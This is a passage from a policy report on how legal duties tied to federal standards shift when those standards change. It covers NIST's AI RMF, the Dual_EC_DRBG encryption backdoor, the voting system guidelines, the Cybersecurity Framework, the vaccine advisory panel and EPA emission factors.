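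The FTC might not choose to act. The White House's AI Action Plan asked it to review its past orders for burdens on AI innovation, and in December 2025 the agency set aside an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws, and several are newly in office after the November elections. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to confirm that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and the states.

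### Contracts and federal purchasing

A private contract keeps the meaning the parties gave it, and NIST cannot release a vendor from a promise to a customer. State law can, however, void some of the terms around that promise. Vendors and their customers often agree that one will cover the other's losses from a lawsuit. Colorado's new law voids such a clause if it would shield a company from liability for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions. Larkfield could still buy insurance, but it could no longer count on a bank to pay for Larkfield's own failures, which makes dropping the bias test more expensive than it looks.

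Federal purchasing rules raise a different problem, because they can conflict with promises a company made under the older text. On July 23, 2025, the same day as the AI Action Plan, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. New contracts must make the vendor pay for removing a model if the agency ends the contract because the model breaks the principles. The order also tells agencies to add such terms to existing contracts where practicable.

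A promise to measure bias probably doesn't conflict with the order, because testing for bias under Measure 2.11 puts no judgment into the model's answers. A promise to correct bias in a particular way is riskier. One complaint in the order concerns a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and the Founding Fathers, when users asked for pictures of them. A developer that had publicly promised to show diverse groups of people by default could be unable to keep both that promise and a federal contract.

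Such a developer could change the promise for all its customers, or sell the government a separately configured model and say so in its policy. The order also gives vendors some room to comply by disclosing information such as a model's instructions and test results. None of this affects Larkfield as long as its product only scores loan applications, because such a scoring model is not a large language model.

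Promises about a company's own staff can also create legal risk. A January 2025 order directed agencies to have contractors certify that they run no diversity programs that violate federal discrimination law. The order also made compliance material to payment, so a false certification could lead to a claim for three times the government's losses. A company that answered Govern 3.1, on diverse teams, by reserving review panel seats by race or sex would have a serious problem with this certification, but Larkfield would not, because its panel draws people from four departments. Companies that mapped their programs to version 1.0 should read what they wrote under the diversity provisions before they sign.

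California's SB 53 allows for some of these conflicts. It doesn't apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a federal contract required a developer to do something its published framework ruled out, the developer might escape California's penalty. The word "strictly" suggests that it wouldn't be enough for the contract to make compliance inconvenient. Even if the exception applied, a developer that kept an outdated framework online would still be telling its other customers something untrue.

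### Discrimination law

Laws against discrimination apply to decisions whether or not they are made with software, and they don't depend on any NIST document. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers employment, and the Fair Housing Act covers housing. If NIST removed every mention of fairness from the AI RMF, it would still be illegal for a bank to turn down a loan applicant because of her race.

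Vendors, as well as the companies that use their products, can face claims. In a federal case in California, Derek Mobley alleges that hiring software from Workday screened him out of more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In 2024 the judge let him argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers, and in 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling included a finding that the software discriminates. Colorado's new law makes explicit that either the developer or the user of a decision system may be liable under the state's discrimination laws, with fault divided between them. Complying with the new law's notice rules is no defense.

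Political change affects how the federal government enforces these laws. In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact. His order can't repeal the disparate impact test, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991, and workers can still sue under it without the government's help. But a company that mainly worried about a federal investigation now has less reason to worry, whatever happens to the AI RMF.

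Even at full strength, discrimination law doesn't replace what NIST might delete. It forbids a result and mostly leaves companies to decide how to avoid it. No general federal rule requires Larkfield to compare approval rates every quarter, and Measure 2.11 is useful because it directs companies to check for bias. Testing also creates records that a plaintiff could later demand, so a cautious lawyer might welcome a reason to test less. Discrimination would still be punishable if discovered, but without testing, discovery could take years.

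The table below covers the position in December 2026.

| Source of duty | Type of reference | Effect of a NIST revision |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | General: "national standards, international standards", with no title or edition | None on the duty to describe an approach; changes what a developer owes if its own framework cites NIST without an edition |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | General, as in California | As in California |
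| Texas H.B. 149 | Undated: "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, or another recognized framework | A new profile moves the defense, but companies can rely on another framework |
| Colorado's 2024 act, repealed before it took effect | Undated: "latest version" of the AI RMF; ISO/IEC 42001 without a year | None now; it would have changed both a duty and a defense |
| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 1, 2027 | None | None |
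| Federal regulations that incorporate a standard | Dated, as 1 CFR Part 51 requires | None until the agency amends the regulation |
| Deception law | Whatever the company's public claim cites | A claim about a named edition keeps its meaning; an undated claim moves, but can mislead customers who expect the old practice |
| Private contracts | Whatever the contract cites | Depends on the wording |
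| Federal "unbiased AI" purchasing order | None | None directly, but promises based on the old text may conflict with the order |
| Discrimination law | None | None on liability; companies lose a prompt to test |

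## Federal technical standards under political pressure: encryption, voting machines and cybersecurity

NIST has not yet published a revised AI RMF, so the best evidence of what happens when officials press for changes to a federal standard comes from older ones. In the 2000s, the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied a random-number generator for a NIST encryption standard and chose constants that could have let it predict the output. In 2025, President Trump ordered changes to the federal guidelines for voting machines. By contrast, companies and agencies still use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which began under President Obama.

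### A random-number generator with a possible back door

Encryption depends on random numbers. When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use these numbers to make secret keys, and anyone who can predict the numbers can read the traffic. Computers collect only a little true randomness, so they stretch it with a formula called a pseudorandom number generator. The generator keeps a secret number called its state. Each time it runs, it produces an output and a new state, so anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

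NIST approved four of these generators in June 2006, in Special Publication (SP) 800-90. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, uses two fixed constants, P and Q. It multiplies its state by Q to get the output and by P to get the next state.

Suppose, using ordinary numbers, that P is 6, Q is 2 and the secret state is 5. The generator outputs 5 × 2 = 10, and its next state is 5 × 6 = 30. An eavesdropper sees only the 10, but if she knows that P is three times Q, she can multiply 10 by 3 to get the next state, 30, without learning the 5. She can then predict everything the generator produces.

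With numbers this small, anyone can see that 6 is three times 2. In the real generator, P and Q are points on an elliptic curve, where multiplying a point is easy but working backward to find the multiplier is impractical. However, someone who picks the two points together can know the multiplier from the start. The real generator also holds back part of each result, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

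The NSA supplied the points. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints an October 2004 email exchange in which John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asked Don Johnson, a colleague on a parallel banking standard, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was essentially the public key for "some random private key". Anyone holding that private key would know the secret multiplier. Johnson added that the NSA had "kyboshed" another way of generating Q, which would have made the multiplier much harder for the designers to know, and had told him not to discuss it publicly.

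The NSA had a legitimate place in this work because federal law requires NIST to consult it on security standards. Kelsey, in *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG*, recalled that federal employees at NIST and the NSA did most of the drafting, and that academics could hardly comment on the banking standard because its documents weren't public. The published version of SP 800-90 listed two authors, both from NIST, but according to leaked files described in Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), the NSA eventually "became the sole editor" of the standard.

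### Six years between the warning and the reversal

In March 2006, before NIST had finished the standard, the Norwegian cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen sent it a paper showing that the generator's output was measurably biased. Two researchers in the Netherlands strengthened the result in May, but NIST approved the generator anyway. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed at a cryptography conference that whoever had chosen P and Q could have kept secret numbers that would let them predict the generator's output. NIST told one critic that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" these numbers, and left the generator in the standard.

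NIST later wrote that it had initially mitigated the problem by letting users generate their own constants. The standard allowed this but advised against it, and NIST would not validate a product with user-generated constants. Federal agencies generally have to buy validated encryption, so a vendor that replaced the suspect constants risked losing its government customers.

A revision in March 2007 made the weakness easier to exploit. Under the 2006 text, software could mix extra data, such as the current time, into each request, which often defeated the back door. The 2007 text added a step that made the back door work again. The official reason was to protect earlier outputs if someone stole the generator's state. Bernstein and colleagues point out that a simpler change would have protected them better without repairing the back door, but they don't show who asked for the step or why. A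 vendor comparing the two editions line by line would have found the new step and a respectable technical reason for it.

On September 5, 2013, the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on classified files leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The *Times* wrote that NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw in the generator. NIST's own validation list showed the generator in dozens of commercial software libraries, although most cryptographers had assumed it was no longer in use. It was also the default in BSAFE, a toolkit that RSA Security sold to other software companies. Reuters reported in December that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million to make it the default, which RSA denied (Entrust, 2013).

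Richard George, a former NSA official, gave an innocent explanation in 2014. He said the NSA wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to choose something so slow, and was happy for others to pick their own constants. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the ban on validating other constants, which was already in a June 2004 draft.

Some products were more exposed than others. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and a larger team tested four libraries, replacing the official constants with ones whose multiplier they knew, since the real one has never become public. Their 16-processor cluster broke a connection made with one version of BSAFE in under three seconds. Breaking one made with Microsoft's library took up to about three hours. A version of OpenSSL, a free library, had passed federal validation even though it failed its own self-test whenever someone switched the generator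 on, so probably nobody had used the generator there.

Five days after the newspaper reports, NIST reopened the standard for comment, and that month it advised against using the generator. It proposed removing the generator in April 2014 and published the final revision on June 24, 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST planned no transition period and told users to switch to one of the standard's three other generators as soon as possible. Those were already approved, so most users could switch without waiting for a new standard.

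Citing a specific edition of the standard would have served customers badly here. Once NIST removed Dual_EC_DRBG, which contained a back door, a vendor that had promised to use "a generator approved in SP 800-90A" had to stop using it to keep that promise. A vendor that had named an earlier edition could have kept using it without breaking its promise.

Some products still contained the generator after the text was withdrawn. In December 2015, six months after the final revision, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks disclosed that an intruder had altered its firewall software. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own Q, and researchers found that someone had replaced it in 2012. Whoever did so apparently exploited the generator's weakness for their own purposes.

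NIST then changed how it works. In 2014 its Visiting Committee advised it to develop enough in-house expertise to reject the NSA's advice when necessary. Kelsey (2015) listed the changes as hiring more cryptographers, building more links with academics and, hardest to define, a change in the "corporate culture" of the computer security division. In 2016 NIST published its rules for developing cryptographic standards, which include transparency and openness as principles, and began an open international competition for encryption that resists quantum computers. Some distrust remained, and ISO later rejected two other ciphers that the NSA had designed.

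These reforms make it harder for another agency to secretly add something to a NIST standard. They offer much less protection against a public instruction from the president, because NIST can follow one and still be transparent about it.

### How state law makes the voting guidelines compulsory

Congress created the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) in 2002 to help states run elections. The EAC publishes the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines, a set of technical standards, and certifies machines that meet them. NIST's director chairs the committee that advises the EAC on the standards. The current edition, version 2.0, dates from February 2021 and has requirements in 15 categories, including security and accessibility.

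No federal law requires states to use certified voting machines, but many states have their own requirement. In Washington, the secretary of state can't approve a voting device unless a laboratory designated by the federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) has tested and certified it. Oregon requires either EAC certification or an examination by a federally accredited laboratory. The EAC certifies a machine only if it complies with the agency's voluntary guidelines, so a change to those guidelines can change which machines a county may legally buy, even if state law doesn't mention them.

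A voting machine maker without a federal certificate loses most of its market, a much greater loss than the few customers a company may lose by ignoring NIST's AI RMF. In September 2026, the EAC certified the first open-source voting system, from the nonprofit VotingWorks, after nearly two years of work. VotingWorks's executive director said it could now offer the system in "just about every state", compared with very few before (Stella, 2026, *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*).

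### The order to ban barcodes

Some voting machines print a paper ballot that shows the voter's choices in words and also stores them in a barcode or QR code. The scanner counts the votes from the code. The voter can't tell whether the code matches the words, although officials can check the paper afterwards.

On March 25, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14248, which directed the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) to amend version 2.0 of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines so that machines would not count votes from barcodes or QR codes, except where voters with disabilities need them. The order also gave the EAC 180 days to start recertifying machines under the new rules and to rescind every certificate based on older ones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Order 14248* (2025).

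The ban has a reasonable technical argument behind it, since voters can't verify a code they can't read. Georgia's legislature had already voted in 2024 to stop counting from QR codes. But the revision was still political, because the order came from a president who has made false claims about the 2020 election, including unsupported ones about Georgia's machines, and it specified the result before the experts had considered it.

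The deadline was the bigger practical threat. By September 2025, the EAC had certified only one system to version 2.0. If it had rescinded all the older certificates, states that require certification could have had almost no new systems to buy, and perhaps doubts about the machines they already owned. A local election official told Votebeat (2025) that he couldn't easily or quickly replace certified equipment worth millions of dollars.

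Vendors and states responded differently to the order. Clear Ballot, a voting-system vendor, announced that it was in "full compliance", though the order was addressed to the EAC, not to vendors. A group of state officials told the EAC of their "strong opposition" in *State EOs and AGs VVSG Public Comment* (2025).

The EAC took a middle course. In May 2025, its commissioners unanimously adopted a policy supporting machines that keep a paper record of every vote, which version 2.0 already required in practice. They then circulated a draft version 2.1 that addressed barcodes. The EAC said the barcode ban was already implicit in version 2.0, because the only machines that can print barcodes are electronic ones that must be accessible to voters with disabilities. On that reading, the exception for accessibility covered the machines the order was aimed at, so the new text might have changed very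 little.

The draft then stalled. Before the commissioners could vote on it, the law required it to go through the technical committee, then to two other boards for at least 90 days and to the public for comment and a hearing. The technical committee postponed its recommendation in July 2025 and held three working sessions that summer.

### What the courts and the president did next

Washington and Oregon had already sued. In January 2026, Judge John Chun of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled the barcode provision unlawful in *State of Washington et al. v. Donald Trump et al* (2026) and permanently barred officials from carrying it out. He found that the order violated the process Congress had laid down by telling the EAC "to reach a particular outcome", according to Merrill's *Washington, Oregon prevail in challenge to Trump election order*. Chun also wrote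 that the EAC could still change the guidelines "independently, and lawfully".

Only two states won the case, but the ruling matters nationwide because there is only one set of guidelines. According to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Strikes Citizenship Proof for Mail-In Voter Registration*, Chun reasoned that the two states couldn't get full relief unless he stopped the EAC from carrying out these provisions at all. The government appealed in March. In April, both sides asked the appeals court to pause briefing, according to documents in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Washington v. Trump*.

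President Trump then removed the people who would have had to vote on the change. One of the four commissioners had resigned in April 2026, and on July 9 the White House dismissed two others and let the last one resign. The White House relied on *Trump v. Slaughter*, a June Supreme Court decision about the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission.

The removals froze the guidelines because any action that the law reserves to the commission needs the approval of at least three members. In August, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026) published a list of what its staff could still do without commissioners. They may keep certifying machines under existing procedures, but nobody may adopt "new or modified" guidelines. Firing the commissioners therefore didn't give the president the power to write the guidelines himself. To get the barcode ban this way, he would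 need the Senate to confirm three new commissioners, who would have to finish the review process.

That could take years. The Congressional Research Service's *Commission Without Commissioners* (2026) counts this as the third time the EAC has lacked enough members to act. The longest gap ran from December 2010 to January 2015, and earlier gaps delayed new guidelines and laboratory accreditation. An EAC adviser told Stella in October that the guidelines were "frozen in time". Version 2.0 is therefore safe from the barcode order for now, but nobody can update it for new security threats either.

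Even a state that wants to change its vote-counting system can take far longer than a software company, which can drop a bias test in an afternoon. Georgia couldn't replace its system in two years. Its ban on using QR codes to count votes was due to start on July 1, 2026, but lawmakers failed to find another method and, a week before the deadline, postponed the change to 2028, according to ABC News' *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms* (2026). That fall, less than two weeks before early voting began, the director of the state election board asked the Trump administration to prohibit QR-code counting, according to Groves's *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines* (2026).

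### The Cybersecurity Framework from 2013 to 2026

The Cybersecurity Framework also began with a president's order. In 2012, the Senate failed to pass a bill on protecting power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure from hackers. On February 12, 2013, President Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which gave NIST a year to develop a voluntary framework with industry. NIST published version 1.0 on February 12, 2014.

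Version 1.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework divided cybersecurity into five functions (identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), and these into categories and 98 subcategories, each describing an outcome. The AI RMF has a similar format. The Cybersecurity Framework had no passing score or certification.

The most disputed part of NIST's cybersecurity framework was about privacy. Obama's order required the framework to include ways to protect privacy and civil liberties, and NIST's 2013 draft had a detailed appendix on them. Companies objected that the appendix went too far, and NIST replaced it with a much shorter section in the final version. The change was a loss for privacy advocates, but the debate took place in public while the framework was still a draft, before anyone had built a program on it.

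In December 2014, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act, which directed NIST to support, on an ongoing basis, a voluntary, industry-led set of standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. The act also barred government agencies from regulating companies with information those companies had given NIST for this work. A later president could still have repealed Obama's order, but doing so would no longer have ended NIST's duty.

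President Trump revoked several of Obama's climate policies in March 2017, but in May he signed Executive Order 13800, which required every federal agency to manage its cyber risk with the Obama-era NIST framework "or any successor document". This undated reference committed agencies to whatever NIST wrote next. The White House ran little risk in making it because it controls both NIST and the agencies. A private company that copied the phrase would give up much more control.

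NIST has revised the framework twice since then. Version 1.1, in April 2018, added material on supply chains and raised the number of subcategories to 108. A draft included a section on measuring cybersecurity. Some companies feared that regulators would use the measurements against them, and NIST rewrote the section as guidance on self-assessment. Version 2.0, in February 2024, extended the framework to organizations of every kind, added a sixth function, "govern", and cut the number of subcategories to 106.

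Even the friendly revision of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework left work for companies that had mapped their programs to version 1.1, because NIST moved, merged and renumbered many of the outcomes. NIST published tables matching the old outcomes to the new ones.

States have also used the framework in their laws. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defense in some data breach lawsuits if their security program reasonably conforms to the current version of the framework or of certain other standards. When a new version comes out, companies have a year to conform to it. The Texas AI law has no such grace period.

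The second Trump administration has kept the framework in use. In August 2026, NIST published *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide to connecting the framework with other standards. On December 2, NIST (2026) released a revised draft that applies version 2.0 of the framework to chip factories and is open for comment until March 2027. One of the draft's listed changes clarifies that the document is "voluntary and non-regulatory". NIST's October draft on technology risk is also meant to align with version 2.0.

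This record is weaker evidence of resilience than it looks, because no president has publicly told NIST to remove a subject from the Cybersecurity Framework. The framework survived three changes of party in the White House because both parties wanted it, and nobody knows what would have happened if one party had not.

### Comparing what made each standard durable

Comparing these three cases can suggest why each turned out as it did, but it can't show how often federal standards fail under political pressure. This section uses them because they are well documented, and it includes one of them because it lasted. NIST has published many other standards that drew no political attention. The public learned about the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG largely through a leak, so there could be similar cases that nobody has discovered.

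| | Dual_EC_DRBG | Voting system guidelines | Cybersecurity Framework | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in statute | General duty to write security guidance for agencies | A 2002 law that sets the steps for any change | A 2014 law, passed after version 1.0 | A 2020 law, passed before version 1.0 |
| Users | Software vendors, many with federal customers | Most states, through their own laws | Federal agencies by order; companies by choice | Mostly companies by choice |
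| Contested content | Two constants whose origin NIST did not explain | Barcodes on ballots | Privacy and measurement, settled in drafts | Workforce diversity, misinformation and climate change |
| Who can change it | NIST | Three of four commissioners, after outside review | NIST, working with industry | NIST, working with outside organizations |
| Time taken | Six years from the 2007 warning to NIST's reversal, then 21 months to final removal | No change 20 months after the order | Two revisions in ten years | No published draft 16 months after the instruction |

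The detail of a statute matters more than its existence, since NIST had legal authority for all of its own documents, including the one with the back door. Congress specified who must review the voting guidelines, for how long, and how many commissioners must approve them, which gave a judge specific requirements to enforce. The laws behind NIST's two frameworks mostly direct it to work with others.

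Wide use can protect a standard, but it can also keep a bad one in use. Agencies, insurers and companies had their own reasons to keep the Cybersecurity Framework stable, and any president who attacked it would have annoyed all of them. Dozens of products also supported Dual_EC_DRBG, but that didn't lead to closer scrutiny, even though the Microsoft researchers' warning had been public since 2007. Vendors could cite NIST's approval, and their customers could cite the vendors' certificates.

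Whether a dispute over a standard can be settled probably depends most on the kind of content in dispute. NIST could settle the arguments over privacy and measurement by cutting or softening text, because that was mainly what companies wanted. The barcode dispute is tied to a disagreement about who won an election, which new wording is unlikely to resolve.

Making a standard hard to change can also prevent needed repairs. The procedures that blocked the barcode ban would also block an urgent security fix while the EAC has no commissioners. NIST needed only five days to reopen its encryption standard once it decided to act. A company choosing a standard to cite has to weigh the risk of a harmful change against the risk that nobody will be able to fix a flaw.

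### Which case the AI RMF resembles

NIST built the AI RMF much like the Cybersecurity Framework. Both are voluntary lists of outcomes grouped under a few broad functions. NIST developed both through public workshops, and Congress has told it to support both kinds of work. If a standard's structure determined whether it survived, the AI RMF should last.

Politically, the AI RMF is closer to the voting guidelines. In both cases, the White House publicly told an agency to change specific content, for reasons tied to a wider political fight. But the AI RMF lacks the protections that have kept the voting guidelines unchanged. NIST's director reports to the commerce secretary, no bipartisan commission has to vote on changes, and no law requires a 90-day review. Washington and Oregon could also sue because their election laws depend on the EAC's certificates. A company that merely cites the AI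 RMF would have trouble showing a comparable injury.

The resemblance to Dual_EC_DRBG is weaker, which is good for companies. The White House published its instruction to NIST, so anyone can check the new edition for the results. The deletion of a subcategory on bias is also easy to see, whereas a vendor could have studied the number Q for years without learning whether someone held the key. The AI RMF has no certificate that would push companies to adopt a bad edit, so a company that disagrees with a deletion can keep the old practice.

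Some supporters of the White House's edits might argue that the changes would make the AI RMF more like the Cybersecurity Framework. They might say that references to workforce diversity and climate change made the document a target, and that presidents of either party could support it without them. The argument has some force because the edits affect only four of 72 subcategories, even on the broadest reading. In 2013, NIST similarly cut most of the disputed privacy text from the Cybersecurity Framework, and the rest of the framework succeeded.

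But NIST made that cut before publication, in response to comments from people who would use the framework. A deletion ordered after publication gives a later president a precedent for ordering the opposite change. If the next administration restores the deleted subjects and the one after that removes them again, the commitments of a company with an undated reference could change every four or eight years. Ohio's one-year grace period would give the company time to adjust, but it would still have to rewrite its program each time.

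## How users replaced federal references that changed or lapsed: vaccines and carbon accounts

Since 2025, two groups have had to decide what to do when a federal text they rely on changes or lapses. State governments, insurers and pharmacies had tied their rules to the advice of a federal vaccine panel. The health secretary replaced the panel, and a court then stopped its work. Companies that calculate their carbon emissions had relied on figures from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which has been withdrawing from producing them.

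### The vaccine panel

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. By June 2025, nearly 600 state and territorial laws and regulations referred to its recommendations, according to *Brief of Amici Curiae States of Arizona, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Maine* (Mayes, 2026), a court filing by Arizona's attorney general for 14 states and Pennsylvania's governor. Some of these laws specify which shots a child needs to start school, while others specify what insurers must cover or which vaccines a pharmacist may give.

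In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. removed all 17 members of the CDC's vaccine advisory panel and chose new ones. *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines* (Kates and Bell, 2026), a brief from the health policy nonprofit KFF, lists the changes to the childhood schedule. The COVID-19 vaccine lost its routine recommendation in steps, beginning shortly before Kennedy replaced the panel, and the hepatitis B vaccine lost its routine recommendation in December. On January 5, 2026, the CDC took four more vaccines off the routine list, including those for influenza and rotavirus. The schedule then covered 11 diseases, down from 17.

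The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On March 16, 2026, Judge Brian Murphy blocked the January cuts, set aside the new panel's votes and barred 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy found that Kennedy had not complied with a law requiring balanced advisory committees. The government appealed only the bar on the appointees. The appeal may have merit, since the chief judge of the appeals court said at an October 6 hearing that Murphy hadn't explained in his order why blocking them was legally justified.

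The appeals court had apparently not ruled by late October, when the docket in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al* listed no decision. On November 10, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) described the matter as still open. As of the October hearing, the vaccine panel had not met since March, so nobody was updating the reference, which had already changed once on its users.

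### Insurers freeze the list

Insurers acted before most of the changes. On September 16, 2025, their trade association, AHIP, announced that health plans would keep covering every vaccine the panel had recommended as of September 1, at no cost to patients, through the end of 2026 (Becker's Payer Issues' *Insurers commit to upholding vaccine coverage standards* quotes the statement). AHIP's members cover more than 200 million people. According to RISE's *AHIP member plans will cover COVID and flu vaccines through 2026*, the announcement came shortly before a meeting where the new panel was due to make recommendations.

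The insurers' pledge is a dated reference, except that it also covers updated versions of the COVID-19 and flu vaccines, which manufacturers reformulate as the viruses change. Without that exception, insurers would have committed to covering the previous year's flu vaccine but not the current one.

Freezing the list protects patients only against deletions. Federal law requires most private health plans to cover what the panel recommends, so an insurer can keep paying for a vaccine that the panel drops but generally can't refuse one that it adds. KFF's *Recent Changes in Federal Vaccine Recommendations* found that of seven federal changes, two removed a coverage requirement, three expanded one and two had no effect on coverage. A company that kept its AI program on AI RMF 1.0 would have more freedom than the insurers, because no general law would make it adopt what NIST added later.

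A fixed list also goes out of date, since one from 2025 can't include a product approved in 2026. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, while the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. It is unclear whether the insurers' exception for updated flu shots covers a new kind of flu vaccine. The pledge as announced also lasts only until December 31, 2026, so an employer can't rely on it for its 2027 health plan.

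### States switch to the pediatricians

On January 26, 2026, three weeks after the CDC's cuts, the American Academy of Pediatrics released its own schedule. This was the academy's first break with the CDC in 30 years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Pediatric group breaks with CDC’s revised vaccine schedule*. AJMC, a managed care journal, reported that twelve other national health organizations endorsed the academy's schedule. Many states had already said they would use the academy's advice. The counts below come from Kates and Bell and from KFF's *Reliance on Sources Other Than CDC/ACIP for State Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), and they include Washington, D.C., as a state.

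| Date | States using another source for at least some childhood vaccines | States using another source for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | 22 | 9 |
| January 20, 2026 | 28 | 25 |
| May 4, 2026 | 30 | 27 |

The split is mostly partisan. By May, all 25 states with Democratic leaders had moved away from the federal schedule for at least one vaccine, as had five of the 26 with Republican governors. Virginia switched in February, after a Democrat succeeded a Republican as governor, according to Healthcare Journal of Baton Rouge's *29 States and D.C. Now Reject Federal Vaccine Guidance*. A later governor could presumably reverse the change.

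These counts make the change look more complete than it is because they cover state recommendations, not state laws. KFF lists Minnesota and Rhode Island as using other sources for all childhood vaccines, but Mayes points out that Minnesota's insurance law and Rhode Island's school entry rules still rely on ACIP's recommendations. Minnesota could therefore recommend a vaccine that is no longer covered by its ban on prior authorization, which stops insurers from requiring approval in advance. A company can make the same mistake by changing the framework named on its website but leaving the old one in its contracts.

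States that did change their rules used different methods. Delaware rewrote its health regulations to use recommendations from the academy and other professional groups, and removed the panel from its school enrollment law. Colorado used an emergency rule to adopt the academy's 2025 recommendations, so a new edition won't change the state's school requirements until the state acts. In a special session, New Mexico's legislature authorized the health department to write immunization rules guided by the academy's advice, which leaves the final decision with a public agency.

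All three states now depend partly on the academy, a private organization that voters can't remove. It is also the lead plaintiff in the case against Kennedy, so parents who side with him have a reason to distrust its schedule, even if its medical advice is entirely sound. States also can't replace every federal reference. Congress assigned the panel to set the list for Vaccines for Children, the federal program that gives free vaccines to eligible children, and no state can substitute the academy's list.

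### Alliances and the problem of many schedules

California, Hawaii, Oregon and Washington formed the West Coast Health Alliance, while ten eastern states and New York City formed the Northeast Public Health Collaborative. The western group issued its own recommendations on COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a respiratory virus) for the 2025–26 season, according to KFF's *Tracking State Actions on Vaccine Policy and Access*.

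Pooling spares each state from assembling its own experts, and insurers probably give more weight to advice from several states than from one. But the members have to agree, and pooling hasn't made them self-sufficient. By January 2026, both alliances were relying on the academy for the childhood schedule. Without the academy, fourteen states would have had to review more than a dozen vaccines themselves.

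This switching causes problems for people who deal with more than one vaccine schedule. Kates and Bell warn that conflicting advice from the federal government, states and physicians is hard for parents and medical staff to follow, and could further lower vaccination rates, which are already falling. Pharmacists face a similar problem. In May 2026, an FDA committee recommended which variant the new COVID-19 vaccines should target. *Who Recommends COVID-19 Vaccines Without ACIP?* (McCrear and Goad, 2026) explains that by October, ACIP had still not issued its usual recommendation on using them. A pharmacy chain with stores in several states has to work out for each state which vaccines its staff may give and to whom.

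### Carbon accounts and the EPA

A company usually can't measure the emissions from making everything it buys. It estimates them by multiplying what it spent by an emission factor, the average amount of greenhouse gas released per dollar of a given product. If a company spent $1 million on office furniture and the factor was 0.2 kilograms per dollar, it would report 200 metric tons.

The EPA published such factors for about a thousand kinds of goods and services, using a model called USEEIO that combines national emissions data with Commerce Department tables showing what each industry buys from the others. In July 2025, the EPA announced it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had built the model. In September, it proposed ending most of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program, under which about 8,000 facilities and suppliers report their emissions each year. The agency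 had already missed its April deadline for publishing the annual national inventory of emissions. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained the inventory through a public records request and posted it.

Companies can keep using the EPA's last set of factors, but these become less accurate as prices and production methods change, and the errors are easy to miss. If prices rise by 10%, a company that buys the same furniture as before will spend $1.1 million instead of $1 million and report 220 tons of emissions instead of 200. An accountant can correct for inflation, but correcting for a cleaner power grid or a new way of making steel requires new data.

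In 2025, Stanford University, the consulting firm ERG and Watershed, which sells carbon accounting software, started the Cornerstone Sustainability Data Initiative to continue the EPA's modeling work. Wesley Ingwersen, who had led work on the EPA's USEEIO model, moved to Stanford to work on the initiative, and ERG had helped build the model as an EPA contractor. The initiative therefore kept some of the people who understood the model, which is probably more useful than having a copy of the software. Its data are meant for companies that used the EPA's, and Watershed's customers are among the obvious users.

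Rebuilding the model privately raises two difficulties. One of the founders earns money from companies that want to report low emissions, so outsiders will want to check the methods more closely than they checked the EPA's. Publishing the methods openly would help. The harder problem is getting data, because Stanford can't compel refineries to report their emissions. If mandatory reporting ended, the private model would have to rely increasingly on estimates.

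### The case for the federal changes

Kennedy said he replaced the panel to restore public trust in vaccines. He also argued that the administration could not otherwise have appointed a majority until 2028. This is a reasonable complaint about any advisory body whose members serve long terms, since voters can change the government without changing its advisers. Supporters add that the new schedule did not eliminate any vaccine. It stopped recommending six for every child, and instead recommended them for children at higher risk or left the decision to families and their doctors. The president had asked officials to compare the American schedule with those of other developed countries, which was a sensible request.

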